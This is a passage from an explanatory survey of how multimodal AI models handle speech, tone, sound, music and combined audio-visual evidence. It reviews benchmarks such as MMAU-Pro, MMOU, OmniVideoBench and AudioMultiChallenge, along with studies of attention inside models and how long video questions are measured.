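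The evidence about captions is more indirect. *It's a Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a model learns to represent time only as well as its training task requires. If most captions could be written from a single frame, a model can learn to match them without following the motion. Tang and colleagues did not report a version of WeMM-Video trained without its captions of fast action. Molmo2-8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, completed more TimeBlind pairs than Qwen3-VL-235B at one frame a second, although it is about thirty times smaller. Its training may explain this, but its design also differs.

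To measure the effect of captions, researchers would need to train two versions of a model with the same encoder, language model and sampling rate, one on captions that describe motion and the other on captions of the same clips that omit it. Comparing them on paired clips would show how much of the gap better captions could close.

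## Hearing speech, sounds and music

A transcript of the kitchen clip records Ruth's "great, thanks" as it would if she were grateful. Her voice stays level, which is evidence that she isn't, since a pleased speaker's voice would usually rise and fall.

A transcript leaves out other things too. Listeners can tell two people apart by voice alone, and can often follow one of them when both talk at once. Echo and muffling give clues to how far away a sound is and what kind of room it is in. Listeners can also tell from the sizzle that a pan is on the heat, and can distinguish the alarm from a kettle or a phone by its high pitch and regular rhythm.

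*MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2026), a listening benchmark, includes a question that depends entirely on tone. In the recording, a speaker repeats roughly the same phrase several times, and the model has to describe how the meaning changes. The correct answer is that the speaker is genuine, then sarcastic, then questioning, then frustrated.

### From sound wave to tokens

An audio encoder usually starts from a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time running across and frequency running up. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and measures the energy at each frequency in each slice:

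S(t, f) = |Σ x(n) · w(n − t) · e^(−2πifn)|²

Here x(n) is the air pressure at time n, f is the frequency, and w fades out everything except the slice around time t. The alarm would appear as a row of short bars at one frequency, and the sizzle as speckle across many frequencies. Ruth's voice would form a stack of curves that rise and fall with her pitch.

Speech recognisers commonly use slices of about 25 milliseconds, which suit speech better than chords. These slices are short enough to catch a consonant, but a slice lasting T seconds can separate two simultaneous tones only if they are at least about 1/T hertz apart, which here is 40 hertz. Middle C on a piano and the next key up are only 16 hertz apart, so a single slice would blur them together if someone played both. The information isn't necessarily lost, because their higher overtones are further apart and an encoder can combine evidence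 from many slices.

The encoder turns the spectrogram into features, and another component compresses these into tokens, ten per second in WeMM-Video. A "thanks" that lasts half a second becomes five tokens. These tokens can represent pitch and loudness as well as words, but whether they do depends on training. A speech recogniser is trained to transcribe words, and the correct transcript is the same whether the speaker is grateful or furious, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve the difference.

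### Tests with sound alone

MMAU-Pro has 5,305 questions, most of them multiple choice, on 49 skills. Its recordings last up to ten minutes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models from the original tests, which covered models from 2025 and earlier. It also shows the score for a system in which GPT-4o received only a transcript of the speech or a written caption of the other sounds.

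| Questions about | Guessing | GPT-4o with text only | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 29.4 | 38.4 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Music | 26.1 | 40.6 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 70.5 |
| Other sounds | 28.3 | 38.6 | 44.7 | 51.9 | 78.2 |
| Direction and surroundings | 21.2 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 36.3 | 88.2 |
| Several recordings | 25.2 | 24.7 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 79.8 |

On speech, GPT-4o Audio scored 30 points higher than GPT-4o did with a transcript, so the models use more than the words. On other sounds, GPT-4o Audio scored only six points higher than GPT-4o did with another model's description of the sound.

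Gemini 2.5 Flash scored nine points below people on speech and 26 below on other sounds. It scored 52 points below them on questions about direction and surroundings, such as whose order a waiter takes first. Those recordings have two channels, one for each ear, and Gemini's standard single-channel mode would lose the difference between them.

The gap on music is small partly because some questions require musical knowledge, and models have read a great deal about music. One question is which raga, a melodic framework in Indian music, a piece uses, and another is who the singer is. Someone who had never studied Indian music could hear every note and still not know the raga, so the human score doesn't measure hearing alone.

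Openly released models have improved a little since then. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) reports 62.6% overall for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, compared with 59.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original tests and 77.9% for people. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) uses only the recordings shorter than a minute, so its MMAU-Pro scores aren't comparable with these.

Scores have risen much further on MMAR, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about speech, music, other sounds and mixtures of them, with recordings that average 19 seconds. GPT-4o Audio scored 63.5%, according to the *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026). The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (April 2026) gave 83.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.0% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the model from Alibaba, which published the report. Models can now answer most questions about short recordings, at least in this test's format.

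Music was the older Qwen3-Omni's weak point on MMAR. *Escape the Language Prior* reports that the version that answers immediately got 77.2% of speech questions right and 56.8% of music questions. The version that reasons first got 78.6% on speech but only 49.5% on music. The paper proposes a training method to counter "late-stage modality collapse", which presumably means that the model relies less on the sound as its written reasoning gets longer. The drop in the music score would fit that explanation, but chance could account for some of it, since only a fraction of MMAR's thousand questions are about music.

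The answers to music questions are also easy to guess from the wording. A model asked which instrument leads a Scottish military march can answer "bagpipes" without listening. Kumar and colleagues credit MuChoMusic, an earlier test of about 1,100 music questions, with exposing how heavily models relied on text. RUL-MuchoMusic is a revised version designed to make the answers harder to guess that way. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says that Qwen3.5-Omni does better on it than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company made this comparison itself, but a lead on this test is less likely to come from guessing.

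### Listening or transcribing

In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how models use words and tone to name a speaker's emotion. The clips averaged 3.5 seconds and fell into four groups. In the first, the words were neutral, such as "It's eleven o'clock", and only the voice carried emotion. In the second, the words and voice agreed, and in the third they conflicted, as in sarcasm. The fourth had no words, only sounds such as laughter and sighs.

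A model that favours one answer can score well just because that answer is often correct, so the team calculated what each model would score if it gave each answer as often as before but at random. If pᵢ is the share of a model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of clips for which i is correct, this score is Σ pᵢqᵢ. Suppose a model answers "neutral" 60% of the time and "angry" 40%, while 10% of the clips are neutral and 30% angry. Answering at random in those proportions would score 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 18%.

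The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest overall average of the six models tested.

| Clip | Recording only (%) | Expected from habits (%) | Recording and transcript (%) | Always naming the commonest emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 34.9 | 12.8 | 41.7 | 16.9 |
| Words and voice agree | 37.6 | 16.9 | 40.2 | 26.5 |
| Words and voice conflict | 36.9 | 22.5 | 42.6 | 39.0 |
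| No words | 15.7 | 9.3 | n/a | 32.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen", but the first row shows that this is too strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The words in those clips convey no emotion, so a model that only transcribed them would score no higher than it would by giving its usual answers regardless of the clip. Gemini scored 22 points above that level.

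But it made little use of the voice. When the words and voice agreed, it scored 38.8% from the transcript alone and 37.6% from the recording, so hearing the speaker didn't help. On the conflicting clips, which are the closest to Ruth's "great, thanks", it did slightly worse from the recording alone than if it had always named the most common emotion. With the transcript added, it scored 3.6 points above that baseline, but with at most 381 questions, the difference could be chance.

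Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an openly released model, did rely heavily on words. On clips with neutral words, its score fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when it received the transcript as well as the recording. The transcript added no information, so it apparently made the model give less weight to the voice.

Even when words and voice agree, no model got more than 43.1%. These low scores are harder to interpret, because the answer options include emotions as close as anger and frustration, and people would disagree about some of these clips too. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the absolute scores. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at hearing tone.

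### Sounds in long videos

A model that recognises a dog barking in a ten-second recording may still miss the same sound in a film. *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about videos averaging 109 minutes. The table covers questions about facts stated in speech, about which sounds occur, and about qualities of a sound such as tempo or loudness. Each question has four options, so guessing would average 25%.

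| Entrant | Facts in speech (%) | Which sounds occur (%) | Qualities of sounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.9 | 78.7 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5 | 37.2 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9 | 32.6 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 43.4 | 38.4 | 52.3 |
| Ola-7B | 28.3 | 30.2 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 28.9 | 25.6 | 29.2 |

The best models identified sounds about half as often as people did. Ola-7B scored highest of the eight openly released models on this task, but even its 30.2% may be no better than guessing.

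These scores depend on vision as well as hearing. One question asks which of four sounds is absent between the moment a wolf picks up a green pot and the moment two wolves are blown away. The model must first find those moments in frames roughly 100 seconds apart, so a model with perfect hearing could still fail. The team also corrected the answer key for nine of the 86 questions about which sounds occur (about 10%), compared with 3.5% of answers overall, so people evidently found some of these questions hard too.

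He and colleagues also grouped the questions by type of sound, and the ranking of models changed from one type to another. Gemini models did well when the answer depended on speech, and worse with music and environmental sounds such as animal noises. Many open models did worse on speech than on music. The team suggests that speech questions require following a longer stretch of video, but the average stretch was 13.1 minutes for speech and 10.7 for music, which seems too small a difference to explain the lower scores. Since the open models often scored near the guessing rate, some of the reversals may be due to chance.

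The team singles out Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus as a strong exception, with the best understanding of both environmental sound and music. The table only partly supports this. The model tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro at identifying which sounds occur, and its six-point lead on the qualities of sounds is four questions out of 65. It trails more clearly on speech, by 16 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on 173 questions. Its scores are unusually even across types of sound, partly because it is weaker on speech.

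The exception also disappeared in a second experiment, which gave models only the stretch of video needed for each question. Most models improved much more on speech than on sound or music, including the two Qwen models, which had previously done better with non-verbal sound. Having to search a long video had made their advantage on speech harder to see.

### Whether speech-trained encoders are to blame

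Many audio encoders are derived from speech recognisers, and many models are better with speech than with other sounds. There is little evidence that the encoders' origin causes this difference, although it is the obvious explanation.

Tang and colleagues took the encoder for WeMM-Video from Qwen2.5-Omni and describe that encoder as based on Whisper, a speech recogniser. If being based on a speech recogniser were a serious handicap, Qwen2.5-Omni should be much further behind people on other sounds than on speech. On MMAU-Pro, the 7-billion-parameter version was 25 points behind people on speech and 31 behind on other sounds, a difference of only about six points. It was nine points behind on music, but the music questions depend partly on knowledge.

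Later training can also change what an encoder preserves. Tang and colleagues continued training WeMM-Video's audio encoder on music and general sounds as well as speech, but they still listed matching soundtracks to videos and detailed music understanding among the skills that needed more work.

The language model may contribute to these failures as much as the encoder does. Chen and colleagues point out that most audio models start as text models and then learn from speech paired with text, which could teach them to treat the voice as secondary. To separate the two causes, researchers would need an experiment like the one that compared V-JEPA 2 with image encoders. They would pair the same language model, trained the same way, with an encoder from a speech recogniser and then with one trained on all kinds of sound. Any difference in the scores would come from the encoder.

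### Spoken conversation

Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* tests whether models can keep track of a spoken conversation. It has 452 conversations of three to eight turns, recorded by 47 people who hesitate, interrupt and correct themselves. A model passes only if its last reply meets every requirement on a list. For example, if a caller asks for a table for six and then says "no, seven, my sister's coming", the reply has to use the second number.

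The table combines the April 2026 leaderboard with a May result for GPT-Realtime-2 reported in *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. The April scores have margins of error of about 4.5 points.

| Model | Replies in | Conversations passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with reasoning | Text | 54.7 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest effort | Speech | 48.5 |
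| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | Text | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Text | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, with reasoning | Speech | 36.1 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech | 34.7 |

GPT-Realtime-2 scored almost 14 points higher than its predecessor, but users may see a smaller gain. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, the model runs at low reasoning effort unless a developer changes the setting.

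The pass rates are low partly by design, because contributors kept talking to a model until it made a mistake and built the test from those conversations. The differences between tasks are more informative. On average, models passed only 18% of conversations involving corrections and 22% of those requiring them to remember something from earlier. In 42 of the memory conversations, what they had to remember was a background noise or the way someone spoke, which no transcript would show. Siegel, writing for Scale's research team, reports that performance was a relative 36.5% lower on tasks of this kind. If he was comparing them with the other memory tasks, models passed about 15% of them and about 24% of the others.

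Scale AI also found that most models did better when synthetic voices read out the users' lines, so scores from clean, synthetic speech probably overstate how well a model will handle a real caller. The company says that models are consistently more accurate when they reply in text than in speech, but on its own leaderboard GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 34.7% of conversations when it replied in speech and 29.9% when it replied in text.

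Models do best when the words contain all the information they need. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model in June, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, scored 97.1% on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning problems, and that other models scored almost as high. The same model also had the highest score on customer-service tasks carried out by voice, but that score was only 52.1%.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* claims that its model recognizes speech better than Gemini 3.1 Pro across a range of languages and dialects. The comparison doesn't include human transcribers, so it doesn't show that either model has reached human level, even though transcription is the task on which machines might be expected to match people. On MMAU-Pro's broader speech questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored within nine points of people.

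Mishearing is still a common reason for users to prefer one model over another in everyday conversation. Scale Labs runs a service where people talk to voice models and choose the better reply. In its March 2026 results, losses in the first few turns were usually due to the model misunderstanding the audio, while later losses had more to do with the content of the reply. Short remarks exposed the most misunderstandings, probably because they give a model few other words from which to infer the meaning.

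## Combining what is seen with what is heard

In the kitchen clip, Ruth makes her request aloud and Owen answers with a nod, so a viewer needs both the sound and the picture to know that he agreed. A model could recognise every word and every object and still miss this, so a test should measure the ability to combine sound and picture separately from the ability to recognise what is in each.

### Measuring integration

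One way is to run a model three times on the same questions: with the pictures only (P), with the sound only (S), and with both (B). The integration gain is what both together add to the better of the two single runs:

G = B − max(P, S)

A high score with both pictures and sound is not, on its own, evidence that a model combines the two. Suppose a test has 100 questions that nobody can answer by guessing. One model answers 78 from the pictures alone, 35 from the sound alone and 80 from both, a gain of 2 over its better single score. Another answers 30, 25 and 60, a gain of 30. The first model would rank higher, although it does almost as well with the sound off.

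A large gain is better evidence that a model relates sounds to pictures, but it isn't proof. If a model could answer 40 questions from the pictures and a different 30 from the sound, it would answer 70 with both. That is a gain of 30, even if the model never related a sound to a picture. For the model that scored 60, at most 55 answers (30 + 25) could have come from the pictures alone or the sound alone, so at least five needed both. This minimum, B − P − S, is usually negative on real tests, and then we can't tell from the scores whether any answer needed both.

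### How much of the gain is speech

On Video-MME-v2, adding the original sound raised Gemini 3 Pro's group score from 38.2 to 49.4. It raised the score of MiMo-v2-Omni, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, from 29.9 to 38.6. The squared scoring exaggerates these gains a little. If errors were independent, Gemini's gain would be between nine and ten points of plain accuracy. There is no sound-only run, so the gain from combining sight and sound is at most 11.2 points for Gemini and 8.7 for MiMo.

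Much of the gain from sound may come from the words alone. Subtitles raised Qwen3.5-397B's score on the same benchmark by 8.8 points, almost exactly as much as real sound raised MiMo-v2-Omni's, and the two models started from nearly the same score. The models differ in other ways, but the comparison provides no evidence that tone, music and background noise added much.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence with *OmniVideoBench*, a test of 1,000 questions about 628 videos up to half an hour long. They ran Gemini 2.0 Flash with and without sound and sorted the questions by the kind of sound involved.

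| Kind of sound | Questions | Pictures only (%) | Pictures and sound (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 762 | 31.0 | 43.2 | 12.2 |
| Other sounds | 147 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 3.6 |
| Music | 91 | 25.3 | 29.7 | 4.4 |

Speech questions make up three quarters of the test but account for about nine tenths of the total gain. Automatic transcripts also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on speech questions but did little for it on the others. That model is old, and newer ones are more even across the three kinds of sound. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.1% on speech, 55.2% on other sounds and 52.8% on music. Its overall score was 61.8%, compared with 82.7% for people.

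A model that does better with speech may still be combining what it hears with what it sees. "What did Ruth say?" can be answered from the sound alone, but answering "Whom did Ruth ask?" requires both hearing her words and seeing Owen nod. Sorting questions by the kind of sound can't separate these two, because both count as speech.

### MMOU and its controls

Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, from the chip company NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, released the *MMOU* benchmark in March 2026. It has 20,000 questions about 11,877 videos, which average almost ten minutes, and the questions are intended to require both pictures and sound. To answer one of them, a model must hear when a horn starts to blare and count the shadows visible on a skating rink at that moment.

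Eleven annotators watched each video in full before writing questions, and a separate group removed any questions that didn't need both pictures and sound. GPT-5.2 then wrote nine wrong options for each question, four based on real events in the video and five invented. The main test has 15,000 questions and a smaller one, test-mini, has 5,000. Five graduate students, who could pause and rewind, scored 84.3% on the main test.

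The table shows how models did on the main test with different inputs.

| Input | Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and sound | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.2 |
| Pictures and sound | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 46.8 |
| Pictures and sound | Qwen3-Omni-30B | 46.0 |
| Pictures only | Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.0 |
| Sound only | Qwen3-Omni-30B | 35.6 |
| Written captions of both | Qwen3-235B | 33.1 |
| Question and options only | Qwen3-235B | 37.5 |

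Goel and colleagues conclude that the questions require both pictures and sound, but a text model that received neither got 37.5% right, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. The option "None of the above" partly explains this, because it appears in about 4,000 questions and is correct in half of them. A model that chose it whenever it appeared and guessed otherwise would score about 21%. Clues in the wording presumably account for the rest.

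Captions lowered the text model's score. They describe the video in general and may omit the detail needed to answer the question. They may also make the wrong options seem more plausible, since four of the nine refer to things that really happen. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the questions require direct access to the recording.

The best openly released omnimodal model, given pictures and sound, beat a picture-only model by less than three points. Because these are different models, the gap doesn't measure how well a model combines the two. Goel and colleagues also ran three models in all three conditions, so integration can be measured within each model.

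| Model | Sound only (%) | Pictures only (%) | Both (%) | Integration gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.1 | 39.9 | 57.5 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.5 | 36.1 | 55.2 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 35.6 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0.0 |

The zero gain for Qwen3-Omni is doubtful, and the model does seem to benefit from having sound and pictures together. Its combined score here is almost ten points below its 46.0% in the main results, with no stated reason. The higher score would give a gain of about ten points. When the models had to write their own answers, which another model graded from 1 to 5, Qwen3-Omni averaged 1.28 with sound alone, 1.62 with pictures alone and 2.81 with both.

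Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain is large, but whether it reflects combination depends on how many answers the wording gives away. Suppose the model gets a fraction w of the questions right from the wording alone, and that on the rest, success with the sound is independent of success with the pictures. A model that used whichever was sufficient, and never combined them, would then score

1 − (1 − S)(1 − P)/(1 − w).

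If w is 10%, the rate for random guessing, this comes to 56.7%, almost all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 57.5% score. If w is 30%, it comes to 44.3%, which leaves about 13 points that could come from combining sight and sound. The text models' scores make the higher value more likely, but Goel and colleagues do not report a text-only score for Gemini.

### A model level with people

Tang and colleagues list Gemini 3 Flash at 84.7% on MMOU. That score is for test-mini, where people scored 82.6%, so the model was about two points ahead on the same questions. The 84.3% score for people is from the main test and isn't directly comparable with the model's score.

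Test-mini seems to favour models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.6% on it, 14 points more than on the main test, while people scored slightly lower than on the main test. The correct answers average 70 words, compared with 26 on the main test. GPT-5.2 had instructions to keep the options similar in length, so a person may have to read about 700 words of options for one question and compare them with a video of twelve minutes or more. This is tiring for people but easy for a language model. Long answers may also contain more clues to which option is correct. Without any video, a small GPT model scored 41.6% on test-mini, and what appears to be the same model scored 23.8% on the main test.

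Test settings can also move a score by more than two points. On *OmniVideoBench*, Tang and colleagues list Gemini 3 Flash at 63.3%, while the benchmark's own table gives 55.1%. Goel and colleagues, who took some of their videos from YouTube, suspect that training on YouTube helps Gemini models in general.

The result shows that a model can match careful people on a large multiple-choice test about videos with sound. It is unclear how much the model combines picture and sound, because there are no picture-only or sound-only scores for Gemini 3 Flash on test-mini.

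### Wrong speakers, invented sounds and contradictions

Some tests target particular failures to combine sight and sound. AV-SpeakerBench tests whether a model can match voices to faces. In Tang and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.9%, about three points above their own largest model. Low frame rates make this task harder. People produce several syllables a second, so a model that gets one frame a second can't follow their lips. It has to rely on cues such as whether a voice sounds like a man's, who is facing whom, and who reacts.

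The same difficulty arises with sounds other than speech. *MAVERIX* (Xie, Kuthiala and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about where a buzzing noise comes from in a clip of two people dancing. The options include a real bee, the dancer in front and the dancer at the back, who might be beatboxing. Someone could recognise the buzz from the sound alone, or describe both dancers from the picture alone, without knowing which answer is right.

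AVHBench, a 2024 benchmark of short clips, uses yes-or-no questions to test whether models invent sounds that the pictures suggest or objects that the sound suggests. In the kitchen clip, for instance, a model that hears sizzling may claim to see the pan, which is never in the picture. Gemini 3 Flash answered 78.5% of the questions correctly, about what a model would score if it knew 57% of the answers and guessed the rest at random. Tang and colleagues' largest model scored 80.3%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model from 2025, had already scored 74.7%.

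Tang and colleagues say that step-by-step reasoning reduces such inventions. In their results, it raised their model's score on SVHalluc, another test of this kind, from 75.3 to 80.3, but the score on AVHBench fell from 80.3 to 80.0.

*C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, August 2026) tests models on recombined pictures and sound. In some items, the evidence is split between the two. A silent video might show every step of a task while a narrator describes only the later ones, and the model has to name the steps the narrator left out. In other items, the two conflict. The video might show a cat knocking over a vase while a voice blames the wind, and the model has to say what happened.

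People answered 88.6% of the questions correctly, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 73.2% correctly. On items that used video and sound, contradictions were harder than spread-out evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.0% on contradictions and 74.0% on spread-out evidence, while Qwen3-Omni scored 36.7% and 53.2%. False explanations of a visible event, like the one about the vase, were the hardest type of item, and models averaged 33% on them.

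Gemini 3 Pro wrote the items, which may help models from the same family, and Qwen3-Omni graded most of the answers. The automatic process may also have left some faulty items, which would lower all scores. When sound and picture conflict, the test's design determines which source to trust, but outside the test a narrator may know something that the camera did not record.

### What happens inside a model

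A model that ignores a sound may not have recognised it, or may have recognised it but not used it. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of a model to find out which. Most of the experiments used the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni.

In one study, researchers took 500 short clips and replaced the soundtrack of half of them with one from another clip. They had a model describe the pictures and sound, and a second model compared its descriptions with human ones. The score for describing the sound was 60% on the normal clips and 23% on the swapped ones. In one example, the pictures showed a car and a woman with a dog, and the only sound was a siren, but the model described engine noise and barking.

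The team then measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. A model processes tokens in a series of layers. In the first few layers, 40% to 50% of the attention from the description's words went to the sound tokens, but that share fell almost to zero in later layers. Attention to the video tokens rose to between 20% and 40% in the middle and later layers.

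The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to find out what the sound tokens contained. A model normally converts the numbers from its last layer into a choice of word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to numbers from earlier layers and to tokens that are not part of the answer. It converted sound tokens into words such as "drill", "engine" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. These words covered 61.4% of what people had heard, even though the model's descriptions scored 23%.

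The model therefore recognised many sounds that it failed to report. The gap of 38 points probably exaggerates how many, because a correct word on any of the sound tokens could count, whereas a description can give only one account. The readable words also appeared mainly in the last five layers, where there was almost no attention from the description to the sound. The information may have been present in earlier layers in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

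Attention alone doesn't establish what causes an answer, so the team also blocked it selectively. On swapped clips, preventing the description from attending to the video in the deeper layers improved the account of the sound, which the pictures had been suppressing. On normal clips, blocking the sound did not make that account worse, so the model had apparently been inferring the sound from the pictures.

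This is a serious problem for tests that use ordinary videos. If a video shows a dog with its mouth open, a model that outputs "barking" will usually be right, and nobody can tell from the answer whether it used the audio.

### Why one kind of input dominates

Text can also dominate the other kinds of input. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute 86% to 95% of the failures they analysed to a model relying on one kind of input and ignoring the evidence against it. They found that 87% to 95% of attention went to text. Selvakumar and colleagues also found that the words of the instruction received most of the attention, and that pictures received more of the remainder than sound did. But a large share for text is partly to be expected, because every answer depends on the question.

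Mukherjee and colleagues compared right and wrong answers, and in most of the comparisons the models spread their attention more evenly when they were right. Easier items might lead to both more even attention and right answers, so this doesn't show that spreading attention more evenly would fix the wrong answers.

One explanation for dominance is that pictures and sound compete during training. Suppose a model adds up the evidence for the correct answer from both sources and assigns that answer a probability p. With the usual training method, the correction to how the model uses either source is proportional to 1 − p. If the pictures alone bring p to 0.95, the correction for sound is only a tenth of what it would be at 0.5. In videos where the source of a sound is visible, a model can therefore stop learning from the sound long before it can interpret sound well. Mukherjee and colleagues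 cite earlier studies in which models came to depend on one kind of input even when the training was fairly balanced.

Another explanation is that developers often add sound last, by attaching a separately trained sound encoder to a model that already handles pictures, as Tang and colleagues did. Selvakumar and colleagues found that their model's word choices closely matched those of the vision-and-language model it was built on. They suggest that the later training did little to make the model use sound.

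Adding sound late doesn't have to be a serious handicap. Tang and colleagues added it late but then did extensive joint training on video with sound, and their largest model did slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash on AVHBench. The amount of joint training may matter more than when it starts.

Weak hearing could also produce some of the same results without any dominance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 14 tasks in *AVI-Bench* and found that most did better on tasks led by vision than on tasks led by sound. A model that hears poorly would show this pattern even if it gave both kinds of evidence equal weight. Swapping soundtracks and blocking attention are better tests of dominance, but so far researchers have used them mainly on small open models.

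### The newest models

Liu and colleagues tested 17 omnimodal models on the part of *OmniCompass* that requires sound. This part has 240 videos and uses the same strict scoring as the visual part. The table gives separate scores for answering questions, finding when something happens, and marking where it is in the picture.

| Model | Answering | When | Where | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 57.4 |
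| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 73.2 | 21.8 | 50.9 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 9.0 | 45.8 | 39.9 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (best open model) | 47.3 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, especially at finding when something happens. The gap between commercial and open models is widest when a model has to connect a sound to something visible. The best commercial model led the best open one by 12.5 points on questions about speech and by 38.9 points on questions that link a sound to a person, action or scene.

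Liu and colleagues tested four of the models with and without sound. Adding sound raised the scores for answering questions by 18.6 to 28.1 points. It raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score for finding when something happens by 29.4 points, but lowered MiMo-V2.5's by 1.5. Scores for marking where something is changed by at most two points, although those questions are also supposed to need sound. The targets fill almost a third of the picture on average, so a model may often do well by marking the most prominent person. If so, a high score for marking the target doesn't mean that the model used sound to decide whom to mark.

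## Following long videos and films

A model can understand every scene of a film and still fail to follow the story, because the event that explains one scene may have happened an hour earlier.

Suppose the kitchen clip opens a film. In the next scene, Owen hides a letter in Ruth's desk while she is out. An hour later she sells the desk, and Owen turns pale as the van drives off. To understand his reaction, a viewer has to remember that Owen hid the letter in the desk, which may have seemed unimportant at the time, and that Ruth probably doesn't know about it.

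*LF-VideoQA* (2026), a test of long answers about what characters believe, includes rules for judging claims about those beliefs. One is that a character's absence from a scene doesn't establish that they believe the opposite of what happened in it. For example, if Ruth doesn't see Owen hide a letter in a desk, she may never wonder whether the desk is empty. Another is that the whole film determines whether a belief is true, so a character who seems deluded for an hour has a true belief if the ending proves her right.

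### The length of the evidence

A long video can have questions that need only a few seconds of it, such as "What colour is the van?" Researchers therefore measure a question's certificate, the amount of video a person must watch to be sure of the answer. EgoSchema, a 2023 benchmark, adds up the separate pieces of evidence. He and colleagues, who made VideoOdyssey, measure the shortest unbroken stretch that contains all of them. If piece i runs from time aᵢ to time bᵢ, the two lengths are

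Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ) and max bᵢ − min aᵢ.

To answer "Why is Ruth annoyed?", a viewer needs the request, the alarm and the reply. Together these might add up to ten seconds, but the unbroken stretch containing them lasts about 85. He and colleagues prefer to measure the unbroken stretch because some answers depend on what doesn't happen. For example, a viewer counting how often a man appears in surveillance footage must also watch the parts without him.

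Questions about long videos don't always have long certificates. *LVOmniBench* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on videos of 10 to 90 minutes, but He and colleagues estimated from a sample of 100 questions that the average question needs only 48 seconds of continuous viewing. They did the same for 16 other benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, including those for LVBench, an earlier test with videos of about an hour.

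| Benchmark | Average video (minutes) | Average certificate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| OmniVideoBench | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 10.4 | 2.5 |
| Video-MME | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| LVOmniBench | 34.5 | 0.8 |
| LVBench | 68.4 | 4.1 |
| VideoOdyssey, sound and pictures | 109 | 12.8 |
| VideoOdyssey, pictures | 109 | 16.0 |

A question's certificate is the amount of video needed to answer it, and long certificates don't by themselves make a test hard. Video-MME has longer certificates than its much harder successor, yet models have almost saturated it. In VideoOdyssey, a minority of questions with very long certificates raise the averages. More than half of the questions in each part of the benchmark need less than three minutes of video.

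### Scores on long videos

LVOmniBench, released in March 2026, has 275 videos and 1,014 questions with four options each. Tao and colleagues rewrote or deleted questions that a Gemini model could answer from the pictures, the sound or the wording alone. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 65.8%. The best openly released omnimodal model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 35.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The paper gives no human score, so we can't tell how many of the models' errors were on questions that people would also get wrong.

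Tao and colleagues examined 153 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash and found that the most common cause was misperceiving sights or sounds, to which they attributed 34% of the errors. They attributed 23.5% to faulty reasoning, 19.6% to looking at the wrong moment and 19% to failing to connect sound with picture. In their appendix, they write that most errors come from failing to locate events, which doesn't match these figures. The categories may overlap, since a model that looked at the wrong moment can also appear to have misperceived the right one.

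Open models made little use of half an hour of sound. Qwen3-Omni scored 35.1% with pictures alone, 35.8% with the original sound added, and 42.2% with a transcript in place of the sound. Gemini 3 Flash did better with the sound than with a transcript, so it evidently used information in the sound beyond the words.

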